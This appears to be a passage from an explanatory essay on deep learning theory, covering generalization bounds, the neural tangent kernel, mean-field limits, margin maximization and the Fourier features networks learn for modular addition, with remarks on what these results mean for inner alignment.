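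test error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1))

where both errors are averages over the cloud Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) takes the place of K ln 2. It measures how far Q is from the prior P, which Dziugaite and Roy centred on the network's random starting weights. They then adjusted the cloud to make the bound as small as possible.

The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is one bit for every 63 weights. A sharper form of the formula limited the cloud's test error to 16.1%, while the measured error was about 3.4%. Across six architectures, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. When a network of the same shape was trained on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

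Wilson (2025) builds a general defence on results like these in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Zhang and colleagues had written that no known measure made these enormous networks look simple. Wilson replies that compressed size is such a measure and that theorists have had bounds based on it for decades. A network that fits true labels compresses better than one that fits random labels, so the bound is lower for the first. On this view, the field was wrong to measure everything a network could have learned instead of what it did learn.

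Wilson reproduces the puzzle with a polynomial of degree 150 to show that it is not peculiar to neural networks. Training penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. The polynomial fits points near a simple curve with low powers and predicts new points well. It can also fit pure noise perfectly by using the high powers. Wilson argues that large networks, like this polynomial, can fit anything but are biased toward simple fits. One of the best bounds he cites, from Lotfi and colleagues (2022), limits the test error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%.

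Language models are harder to bound. Neighbouring words aren't independent examples, and the usual loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct next word a probability arbitrarily close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) counted whole documents as examples, and limited the loss by mixing a small, equal probability for every word into each prediction. To keep K small, they started from random weights and let training change them only along a limited number of directions chosen at random beforehand. The file then needs to record only how far training moved along each direction.

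"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" proves that a compressed version of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, is wrong in its top guess for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at most 96.41% of the time. Guessing at random from the whole vocabulary is wrong 99.99% of the time, so the bound proves that the model learned at least a little. The bound applies only to the compressed model, which needed 10.53 bits per token on new text, against 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. For the ordinary model, the method gave a bound of 70.76 bits per token, much worse than the 15.62 bits of random guessing.

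Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models get better bounds, which would be remarkable because classical bounds get worse with size. Their figures support this only weakly. As models grew from 124 million to 849 million weights, the bound on bits per token improved from 12.12 to 12.01, but the bound on the error rate of the top guess worsened from 96.41% to 96.51%. They tuned the larger models less thoroughly, so the comparison may understate the benefit of size.

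Later bounds apply to models closer to those in use. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats single tokens as the examples, which greatly increases n, since the web text that Lotfi and colleagues used has more than nine billion tokens. According to Wilson, a co-author of both papers, this work and *Larger language models provably generalize better* by Finzi and colleagues (2025) give non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights, without first restricting the weights to a few directions. He adds that the bounds of Finzi and colleagues follow the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for how a language model's loss falls as its size and training data grow.

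### How much the new bounds explain

The older bounds failed by their own standard. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity gave vacuous results for networks that clearly generalized, and in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments the norm and margin bounds rose while test error fell. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds have fixed some of these problems. They fall below 100%, distinguish true labels from random ones, and in some cases improve as models grow. These advances needed a better concept, the simplicity of the trained network instead of the size of its function class, but hardly any new mathematics.

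The repair may be incomplete. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that a bound on an altered network doesn't explain the original one. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a simple classifier with an excellent bound, but their theorem rules out extending that bound to the classifier that training produced. Compressing a deep network, or adding noise to its weights, may also remove the memorized detail that made the original hard to bound. Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. That is a fair reply for many image classifiers but a poor one for the compressed GPT-2. The newer language-model bounds are the better answer because they don't need this kind of compression.

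A second gap remains even if every bound becomes tight. The formula requires the training error and K, which can be measured only after the network has been trained and compressed. The theorem explains why a network that fits the data and compresses well will also do well on new data. Existing theory doesn't explain the inductive bias that leads training to such a network when so many others also fit the data. Wilson describes a possible reason, that simple solutions occupy much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, but he says it is still an open question why larger models compress better.

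### What a tight bound would leave open

Inner alignment needs that missing half, and a tighter bound wouldn't supply it. Suppose that, of the models that turned statements into questions, one with the grammatical rule compresses to 10,000 bits and one with the word-order shortcut to 5,000, and that both make no errors on a million training questions. The formula limits the test error of the first to 5.9% and of the second to 4.2%. Both bounds are correct, but the network with the wrong rule gets the lower one because its rule is shorter.

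The theorem holds for any prior P fixed in advance, whether or not training tends to produce the networks that P makes likely, so P alone doesn't show which networks training will produce. If P matches training poorly, the bound is looser. A tight bound is therefore some evidence that the networks training tends to produce are similar to those P makes likely, but many different solutions can have the same P(h) and the same training error, and the formula gives them all the same bound.

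Wilson's defence is compatible with this. He describes experiments in which researchers joined separately trained networks by a path through the space of weights, along which the training loss stayed close to zero. The networks along the path compute different functions and give different answers on test examples, but judged by test error they are all about equally good.

Bounds on test error extend, in weaker form, to some new situations. If no kind of input becomes more than c times as common, the new error is at most c times the old test error, because each mistake becomes at most c times as frequent. For example, a network with a test error of 0.1% will be wrong at most 5% of the time after a shift in which no input becomes more than 50 times as common. This is useful for moderate changes, such as a clinic starting to see more elderly patients. It fails for the CoinRun agents because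 levels with the coin in a new place had zero probability in training, so no finite c satisfies the condition.

Bounds are better suited to certification and to planning how much data to collect. If a finished network is tested on examples that played no part in its training, there is one candidate and K is zero. The formula then requires about 15,000 examples to estimate the test error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Getting the same guarantee from the training data alone takes about 35 million examples for a network that compresses to 10,000 bits. This is why engineers hold back a test set and seldom calculate a bound from the training data.

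The formula also lets people choose what counts as an error and which source to sample. To get a guarantee about CoinRun levels with the coin in random places, someone could generate 15,000 of them and count how often the agent missed the coin. This would give an error rate accurate to within one percentage point. They would not need to know anything about what the agent had learned, but the guarantee would cover only levels generated in the same way.

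## Convergence guarantees and the infinite-width limit

The generalization bounds just described start from the training error of a trained network. Convergence guarantees concern how training reduces that error. Work on these guarantees also produced a formula for the whole function that a network learns, which the critics say is missing from deep learning theory. The formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks whose internal features stay fixed during training.

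### What a convergence guarantee leaves open

A model with two weights illustrates what such a theorem covers. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it trains on one example, with input (1, 1) and correct output 2. The training loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero for every pair of weights that adds up to 2.

Each step of gradient descent subtracts η(w₁ + w₂ − 2) from both weights, which multiplies the error w₁ + w₂ − 2 by 1 − 2η. If the step size η is ¼, the error halves with each step, and after 20 steps it is less than a millionth of its starting value. This is a complete convergence guarantee, because it holds from every starting point and gives the exact rate.

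If one run starts at (0, 0) and another at (1, −1), both begin with an error of −2, so their losses are equal at every step. But the first run ends at (1, 1) and the second at (2, 0). On the new input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 2. To predict these outputs, we have to follow the weights. In each run, both weights always change by the same amount, so their difference keeps its initial value, which determines which zero-loss solution training reaches.

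Convergence is much harder to prove for a neural network, because its loss is not a simple bowl with one lowest region. But around 2018, several teams proved that gradient descent brings the training loss of a sufficiently wide network close to zero. These theorems generally hold for random labels as well as true ones, so they don't distinguish a network that has memorized its answers from one that has found a rule.

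### Arora's case for studying the path

Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton who works on deep learning theory, made this criticism in a 2019 talk called *Is Optimization a sufficient language to understand Deep Learning?* Theorists had conventionally aimed to find the lowest possible value of the objective as fast as possible. Arora argued that this value does not fully capture important things that happen along the path of gradient descent, and he wanted theorists to study the path as well.

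One of his examples was matrix completion, the problem of filling in the missing entries of a table. A film service might use it to guess how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. Take a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, ?). Any number in the last place fits the three known entries. If the table has rank one, meaning that its rows are proportional, the missing number is 6. A classical method instead minimizes the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, as a convenient substitute for its rank, and gives 1.

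Arora, Cohen, Hu and Luo filled in larger tables using a product of several matrices, which they trained by gradient descent on the known entries with no penalty for high rank or a large norm. Other researchers had conjectured that a product of two matrices would end at the table with the smallest nuclear norm, but the new experiments suggested otherwise. With three or more matrices, the method recovered the missing entries better than nuclear-norm minimization when few entries were known. The team's partial analysis of the training path attributed this to gradient descent's tendency towards low-rank tables, which gets stronger as the number of matrices grows.

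Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, sped up training considerably on this task but recovered the missing entries slightly less well.

Arora's question differed slightly from the safety researchers'. He still measured success by a kind of test error, since the missing entries come from the same table as the known ones. But he had shown that even someone who cares only about test error may need to know which solution training reaches.

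### The neural tangent kernel

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) had already found a case where the whole path can be calculated. Their result is easiest to follow in four steps.

1. *Linearize the network.* Close to the starting weights θ₀, the network's output on an input x is approximately

   f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly each weight affects the output. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x.

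2. *Measure how inputs affect each other.* Training on an example x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′; θ₀). This changes the output on x in proportion to

   K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

   The function K is the neural tangent kernel. If K(x, x′) is large, training on x′ has a large effect on x.

3. *Let the width grow.* In a finite network, K depends on the random starting weights and changes as training moves them. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed function and stays there throughout training. It depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights.

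4. *Solve for the trained function.* With squared loss and very small steps, training ends at

   f∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the network's function before training, X is the set of training inputs, and y contains their labels. The list k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each training input, and the matrix G contains the kernel values between every pair of training inputs.

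The model with two weights is already linear, so the formula should give the same outputs. Its gradient is the input, so K is 2 between (1, 1) and itself, and 1 between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Starting from weights (0, 0), the formula gives 0 + 1 × ½ × (2 − 0) = 1. Starting from (1, −1), it gives 1 + 1 × ½ × (2 − 0) = 2. Both match the outputs found above by following the weights.

The formula implies that the training loss falls to zero for any labels if all the eigenvalues of G are positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that this condition holds for networks with at least two layers and a non-polynomial nonlinearity when the inputs lie on a sphere. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the smallest eigenvalue sets the overall speed of convergence.

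The other eigenvalues determine the order in which the network learns. The part of the error that belongs to eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the training time. For a batch of 512 MNIST images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated that the two largest eigenvalues were 0.0457 and 0.00108. A wide network therefore corrects the first part of its error, which is nearly the same for every image, about 42 times faster than the second.

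The formula also gives the distribution of solutions across random seeds. Before training, the function f₀ of an infinitely wide network follows a Gaussian distribution, so f∞ does too. Its average is k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y, and its spread is zero on the training inputs but not necessarily elsewhere. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of widths 50 and 1,000 on four points of a circle, using ten random starts for each width. The average and spread were close to the prediction at both widths.

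### A formula for the learned function

This result is a counterexample to the claim that deep learning theory never asked which function a network learns. The formula gives an output for every input, including inputs that the source of the training data could not produce. If a network really trained this way, a developer could calculate its response to an unfamiliar input without training it.

The algorithm is also known. Apart from the remaining effect of its random initialization, the trained network on every task computes the similarity between a new input and each training example, using a fixed measure, and adds up these similarities with coefficients that depend on the labels. This is kernel regression, which statisticians understood long before anyone connected it with neural networks.

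A drawback of the tangent-kernel limit is that the similarity measure is fixed before the network is trained on any labels. A network for recognizing spam might usefully develop a feature for suspicious links, because links help separate spam from ordinary mail. In the limit, each hidden neuron's activity on a given message changes by a vanishing amount, so no such feature can develop. The tiny changes in the lower layers still add up, and Jacot and colleagues show that they contribute a separate term to the kernel. Some accounts therefore mislead when they say that only the last layer learns noticeably.

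Fixed features can still work quite well. Arora and colleagues calculated the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network with ten layers and used it to classify CIFAR-10 images. It classified 77.4% of them correctly, a record for kernels not tuned by hand. But finite networks can outperform their own tangent kernels, and Simon and colleagues point out that linearized models often overestimate how many examples a network needs. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear in the weights. The formula may therefore describe small adjustments to a trained model better than it describes the long training that gave the model its features.

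### Lazy and rich training

Training is *lazy* if the network's internal features hardly change, and *rich* if they change substantially. The same network can train either way. Chizat and colleagues, who coined the term "lazy", showed this in an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce. The experimenters train a student network with 200 neurons to imitate a teacher network with three, and multiply the student's output by a constant α. When α is 30, the loss falls while the student's weights barely move. When α is 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the directions of the teacher's neurons.

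With a large multiplier, a tiny change in the weights has a large effect on the output, so the network fits the data while its features barely change. Width can have the same effect. Suppose a network adds up N hidden neurons and divides the sum by √N. If all the neurons shift in the same direction, each needs to shift by only 1/√N to change the output by 1. That shift is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and approaches zero as the network widens, which is why the features stay fixed in the limit that Jacot and colleagues studied. If the network divides by N instead, each neuron has to shift by about 1, however many there are.

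Dividing by N leads to the *mean-field limit*, in which networks do learn features. Several teams worked out this limit for two-layer networks in 2018. The name comes from physics, where physicists can describe a gas by the distribution of its molecules without tracking each one. The output of such a network is an average over its neurons, so theorists can likewise track the distribution of neurons during training. Each neuron responds to the combined output of all the others, and the neurons' responses together must produce that same output.

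Yang and Hu (2021) extended the idea to networks of any depth and classified the possible limits. The limit depends on how each layer's weights, the random starting values and the learning rate scale with width. Some choices make training diverge or stall. Under the rest, the network either behaves like a fixed kernel or learns features. One feature-learning choice, the *maximal update parameterization* or μP, lets every layer change as much as possible without making training diverge. The tangent-kernel limit therefore results from one way of scaling the network, not from infinite width itself.

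Even so, there is no general counterpart of f∞ for networks that learn features. The first open problem listed in Telgarsky's *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory* is to find the conditions under which gradient descent learns features. Telgarsky calls the tangent kernel the only general tool and uses it as the baseline for what a network can do without learning features. Glasgow (2024) proves that two-layer networks can beat this baseline on a task where the label depends only on whether two of the input's many coordinates have the same sign. The proof fails for the standard starting weights and for the three-coordinate version of the task. According to Telgarsky, mean-field results require special data, two layers and a modified form of gradient descent, and no general separation from the kernel is known for practical networks, including transformers.

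Depth raises the same issue as width. In very deep networks of the kind used for language models, each layer adds a correction to the output of the layers before it. To keep the total from growing too large, theorists can divide each correction by the number of layers or by its square root. Simon and colleagues report that the two choices lead realistic networks such as transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't yet clear which limit matters more.

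### How many examples modular addition takes

The difference between fixed and learned features can be very large. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves this for modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 9 + 5 is 2.

They studied a two-layer network on two versions of the task. In classification, the network takes a and b as input and must output their sum, so there are p² possible examples. In regression, it takes a, b and c and must output whether c is the correct sum, so there are p³.

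| Version | Possible examples | Needed with a fixed kernel | Enough with learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | p³ | a constant fraction of p³ | about p² |
| Classification | p² | a constant fraction of p² | about p^(5/3) |

The last column omits constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the requirements grow with the size of the clock. When the clock is eight times as large, the fixed kernel still needs the same share of all possible examples. With learned features, the sufficient share falls to about an eighth of its previous value in regression and about half in classification.

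The proof for fixed kernels relies on a symmetry. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Training from random weights would be exactly as hard if the symbols were shuffled. A kernel method must therefore do equally well, on average, on the true addition table and on every shuffled version of it. But after n examples, its output is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input, whose form does not depend on the labels. Unless n is a constant fraction of all possible examples, these functions can't approximate so many different tables, and the expected squared loss is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero.

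Yet the same kind of network can reach zero training loss. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that its tangent kernel can fit any consistent set of labels once the width is somewhat larger than n/p. The convergence guarantee therefore holds even though the network has not learned to add.

The better figures apply to networks that fit the training data while keeping their largest weight small (in classification, small compared with the margin). The researchers built one by hand from sine and cosine waves, which shows that such networks exist. In their regression experiments, gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight also found networks whose largest weight did not grow with p. But the theorem about learned features describes only the endpoint of training, and doesn't prove that gradient descent will reach it.

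The fixed-kernel result is also incomplete, because it concerns squared loss, and a network can have a large squared loss while still giving the correct sum the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a fixed kernel must also get many sums wrong. Their experiments suggest that real networks start in the lazy regime on this task and enter the rich regime only after they have fitted the training data, and one explanation of grokking builds on this.

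### What the mean-field work is good for

The split between fixed and learned features helped change the mind of one of the field's critics, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan. In *Quick Paper Review*, he reviewed Simon and colleagues' case for a scientific theory of deep learning and was sceptical of its stronger claims. In another post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, he wrote that Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels did the most to end the field's optimism. A few days after the review, in April 2026, he wrote that he had perhaps been too harsh.

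Chan had mostly associated infinite-width theory with the tangent kernel, which he found beautiful but wrong about how networks learn. He already admired μP, but had credited it to the brilliance of one researcher, Greg Yang. On reading further, he found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain on how signals pass through a random network layer by layer. Chan concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed. He did not concede that it explains why oversized networks generalize or which features they learn. He also still thought the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter were damning for the older bounds.

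Dmitry Vaintrob, who leads a learning theory research team and whose comments prompted Chan to look again, makes a stronger case. One critic objected that results about wide networks hardly depend on the training data, so they can't explain anything a network learns from the data's structure. Vaintrob agreed that this is true of most tangent kernel work, but replied that mean-field predictions do depend on the data.

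He supports the mean-field picture with a small experiment. He trained a wide two-layer network on inputs with two coordinates and plotted each neuron as a point, which gave a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. He then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each reacting only to the finished network. They formed the same clover leaf, and a network built from them had a similar loss. So in this case, the network's combined output was enough to determine how its neurons were distributed. But the experiment started from a trained network, so it tests whether the theory is consistent, not whether it can predict a solution in advance.

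Vaintrob's best example of a real prediction is again modular addition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel used mean-field methods to calculate what a two-layer network learns, and derived an algorithm based on waves. They also predicted how much of the data a network needs before it switches from memorizing to generalizing. Their calculation is much closer to what inner alignment requires than a bound on test error is, because it identifies the algorithm. But it assumes Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent, and a task whose structure is completely known.

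The clearest practical product is more modest, a way to find a good learning rate for a large model by testing values on a small one. Engineers have to choose the learning rate and other settings, called *hyperparameters*, before training begins, and trying many values on a very large model is too expensive. With the usual scaling, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, but with μP it stays roughly the same.

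One reader who had studied μP after Chan's post replied that it only keeps the size of the network's internal signals stable, and that he doubted it would lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. Chan agreed that safety was probably not its main application. He had brought up μP as an example of a success in deep learning theory, because people dismiss the field for having none.

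## Which solution gradient descent prefers: margins and modular addition

No general formula gives the function that a feature-learning network learns, but in some cases theorists can prove which of many perfect solutions gradient descent prefers. The best understood preference is for solutions that classify every training example by a large margin. For one toy task, modular addition (adding as on a clock), theorists can derive the features inside the network from this preference alone.

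### The search for a hidden preference

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. On MNIST, 32 hidden neurons were enough to fit every training image. The test error kept falling as the networks got wider, even though extra neurons could not improve the fit and, on the classical account, should have made overfitting worse.

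To check that the wider networks weren't just better able to represent the true rule, the researchers trained a network with four hidden neurons and relabelled all the MNIST images with its answers. Any network with at least four hidden neurons could represent this rule exactly, but test error still fell with width. Replacing 5% of the labels with random ones did not cause significant overfitting either. The researchers argued that most of a large network's solutions that fit the training data perfectly would generalize terribly, so training must lead to one that is simple in some sense. They suggested that it might have a small *norm*, meaning that its weights are small overall.

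A preference for small weights can lead to a different kind of preference among functions. Take a ReLU neuron, which passes on positive inputs and otherwise outputs zero. If its incoming weights double and its outgoing weight halves, the network computes the same function. Let u be the size of the incoming weights and v the size of the outgoing one. For a fixed product uv, the penalty ½(u² + v²) reaches its minimum, uv, when u and v are equal. Penalizing the squares of all the weights therefore amounts to penalizing the sum of uv over all the neurons, which favours functions built from few neurons. Neyshabur and colleagues note that for n training examples and a single output, n + 1 neurons are enough to reach the optimum, however many are available.

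### The maximum-margin theorem

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gave the first exact answer, for linear classifiers. Such a classifier computes w · x from its weights w and an input x, and predicts the label y, +1 or −1, from the sign. The paper assumes that the data are *separable*, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. In the simplest version, each example adds e^(−m) to the loss, where m = y(w · x). The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing throughout training. The predictions depend only on the direction of w, not on its size.

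Soudry and colleagues proved that, for a small enough step size and any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which y(w · x) is at least 1 on every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set, so the growing first term eventually dominates. The direction of the weights therefore converges to that of ŵ, which defines the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points.

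This happens because each example moves the weights in proportion to e^(−m). As the weights grow, this factor shrinks much faster for examples far from the boundary than for those nearest to it, so eventually only the nearest examples have much effect. The weights then point along a weighted sum of those examples, and a separating classifier with this property is the maximum-margin one.

Suppose there are two training points, (3, 1) with a positive label and (−3, −1) with a negative one. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ > 0 classify both correctly, so many lines through the origin separate them. The shortest weights for which 3w₁ + w₂ is at least 1 are (0.3, 0.1), and these give the maximum-margin boundary. On the unseen point (−1, 2) their output is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the prediction is negative. The weights (0, 1), which use only the second feature, also classify both training points correctly,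 but they classify the new point as positive. Their boundary is 1 unit from the training points, while the maximum-margin boundary is about 3.2 units away.

The training data allow either answer for the new point, but we can use the theorem to predict which one gradient descent will eventually give, whatever the starting weights. In the two-weight model with squared loss, training stopped once the error was zero, so the starting weights permanently affected the result. Here the weights grow forever, so the effect of their starting values fades.

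The influence of the starting weights may fade extremely slowly, however. Suppose training on the same two points begins at (−1, 3) with a step size of 0.05. Both examples push the weights along (3, 1), so after t steps the weights are close to (−1, 3) + (0.3, 0.1) ln t. The new point's score is then 7 − 0.1 ln t, which turns negative only after e⁷⁰, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, steps. After a million steps, the training loss is about two millionths, but the classifier still gives the new point the opposite label from the maximum-margin classifier. If training starts at (−0.1, 0.3) instead, the label changes after about 1,100 steps. In general, the loss falls like 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/log t.

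The prediction also depends on units. Halving the unit of the second feature doubles its values, so the training points become (3, 2) and (−3, −2). The maximum-margin weights are now proportional to (3, 2), and the new point, recorded as (−1, 4), scores −3 + 8 = 5. Its predicted label changes to positive although the objects have not changed. Levine's linear policies in the coin game depend on the encoding in the same way.

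The solution that training reaches also depends on the optimizer. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million passes through a small data set. It classified every training point correctly, as gradient descent did, but it did not converge to the maximum-margin classifier. This seriously restricts the maximum-margin result, because Adam and its variants are standard for training language models.

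The theorem explains a puzzling pattern in ordinary networks. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. In the linear case, the growing weights make every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones, so the loss on misclassified examples rises even while their number falls. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate classifier.

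### From lines to networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants usually added to each neuron's input) are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers.

Making the weights larger makes every margin larger without changing any prediction. Lyu and Li therefore divided the smallest margin in the training set by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights. They proved that a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough to guarantee every example is classified correctly. The smoothed and exact versions become equal in the limit.

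The conclusion about the endpoint is weaker than in the linear case. Lyu and Li proved that the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the *KKT conditions*, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. For a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin solution satisfies them. A network can have many local optima, so a point can satisfy the conditions without having the largest possible margin. Even a theorem that guaranteed the maximum margin might not identify the function the network learns, because a nonlinear network can have many different maximum-margin solutions of equal norm. Soudry and colleagues expected gradient descent to have further biases that select among them.

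Their slow rate carries over too. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 passes, and with a constant step size the normalized margin reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss shrank, the margin reached about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Few people would train a network that long, so the limit in the theorem may be far from the networks people use.

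### Adding on a clock with waves

Modular addition is addition on a clock, here one with a prime number p of hours. Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer trained on this task and found that it had turned addition into rotation. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) tries to use the margin to explain why training leads to this method rather than one of the many others that would work.

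The algorithm places the numbers evenly around a circle. For a chosen frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of the remainder. Each possible answer c receives the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sum 5 + 4 gives the correct answer, 2, a score of 1. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, get 0.62, so the correct answer wins by 0.38. But if the network averages the scores from the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the correct answer still gets 1 and every wrong answer gets −0.17. The lead grows to 1.17 because the waves agree only at the correct answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

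Mathematicians call this a Fourier method, after the technique of breaking a signal into waves. A network can carry it out with very simple neurons, like those Morwani and colleagues studied. Each neuron adds a number u_a for the first input to a number v_b for the second, squares the result, and multiplies it by an output weight w_c for each possible answer. The square contains the term 2u_a v_b. If u and v are cosine waves with angles α and β, this term equals cos(α + β) + cos(α − β), and the first cosine depends on the sum of the angles. Several neurons with shifted waves can cancel the unwanted terms.

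A network of the same kind can also store the whole addition table, using two neurons for each pair (a, b). The first neuron computes a square that is large only when both inputs match the pair, and the second subtracts the part that comes from a single match. Together they output the stored answer for that pair and zero for all others. This method works for any table, including a random one. Both networks get every sum right, but the weights of this one contain no distinctive waves.

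Morwani and colleagues showed that, among networks whose weights have a norm of at most 1, only those whose weights form waves can have the largest possible margin. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, on the pair of inputs where this difference is smallest.

1. *Replace the worst case with an average.* Average the lead over all pairs, and compare the correct answer with the average wrong answer instead of the best one. This quantity is never smaller than the margin, and it is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons.
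2. *Write one neuron's contribution in terms of waves.* It is proportional to the sum, over the frequencies j, of û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j), where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in the weights u, and likewise for v and w.
3. *Find the best neuron.* Each term is a product of three strengths, so spreading a neuron over several frequencies is wasteful. If it splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2. The two products together come to only 71% of what one frequency would give. The best neurons therefore use a single frequency.
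4. *Return to the worst case.* Combine 4(p − 1) of these neurons so that the correct answer has the same lead on every pair and over every wrong answer. The average and the worst case are then equal, so no network can do better.

In every maximum-margin network of at least this width, therefore, each active neuron uses one frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Studying how training separates categories has thus determined the weights, except for their scales, their phases and how the frequencies are distributed among neurons.

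In an experiment with p = 71 and 500 hidden neurons, gradient descent approached the predicted margin, and almost all of each neuron's input wave was at one frequency. The theorem doesn't cover a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, but that network came close, typically with about 90% of the wave at one frequency. The memorizing network described above would have needed 10,082 neurons for this task, so it was not an option in the experiment.

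The derivation requires squared activations and a penalty based on the cubes of the neurons' sizes, which matches the way this network's output scales with its weights. It describes the lowest point of the penalized loss as the penalty approaches zero, but doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches it. Morwani and colleagues also explained the waves rather than predicting them, because others had already found them by taking a network apart.

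The theorem also assumes that training includes every pair of numbers, so no new inputs remain, and the memorizing and wave-based networks give the same answer everywhere. It therefore predicts the network's algorithm, while the data already fix its behaviour. The linear theorem instead predicts how a classifier with a known algorithm behaves on new points. When some pairs are missing from training, as in the sample-size results of Mohamadi and colleagues and in experiments on grokking, the network's algorithm determines its answers on those pairs, so predicting the algorithm also predicts behaviour on new inputs.

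### Which features come first

A margin theorem describes the limit that training approaches, but developers always stop before reaching it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives an account of how training proceeds in two-layer networks that start with very small weights. The training loss of such networks often stays nearly flat for long stretches between sudden drops.

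At the start, every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output. A dormant neuron's direction changes much faster than its size. The neuron turns towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error, while the loss hardly moves. The first neuron to grow large enough becomes active, and the loss drops as the active neurons adjust to each other. Their new output changes the remaining error, so the dormant neurons turn towards something else, and each step of the staircase adds a feature.

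For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues predict that the network learns frequencies in decreasing order of their strength in the encoding of the numbers. The encoding assigns each number a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. If the pattern contains a strong slow wave and a weak fast one, the network learns the slow wave first.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend this to sequences of k elements and to any finite *group*, a set of reversible operations that can follow one another, such as rotations or card shuffles. Every group has its own version of waves, called irreducible representations. Among those not yet learned, the next to appear is the one with the largest value of

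‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C n)^((k−1)/2)

Here ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the strength of representation ρ in the encoding, n is the dimension of ρ, and C is 1 or 2 depending on whether ρ is real or complex. On a clock with a prime number of hours, C and n are the same for all the relevant waves, so only strength counts. If one wave is twice as strong as another, its advantage is 2³ = 8 when the network adds two numbers and 2⁶ = 64 when it adds five.

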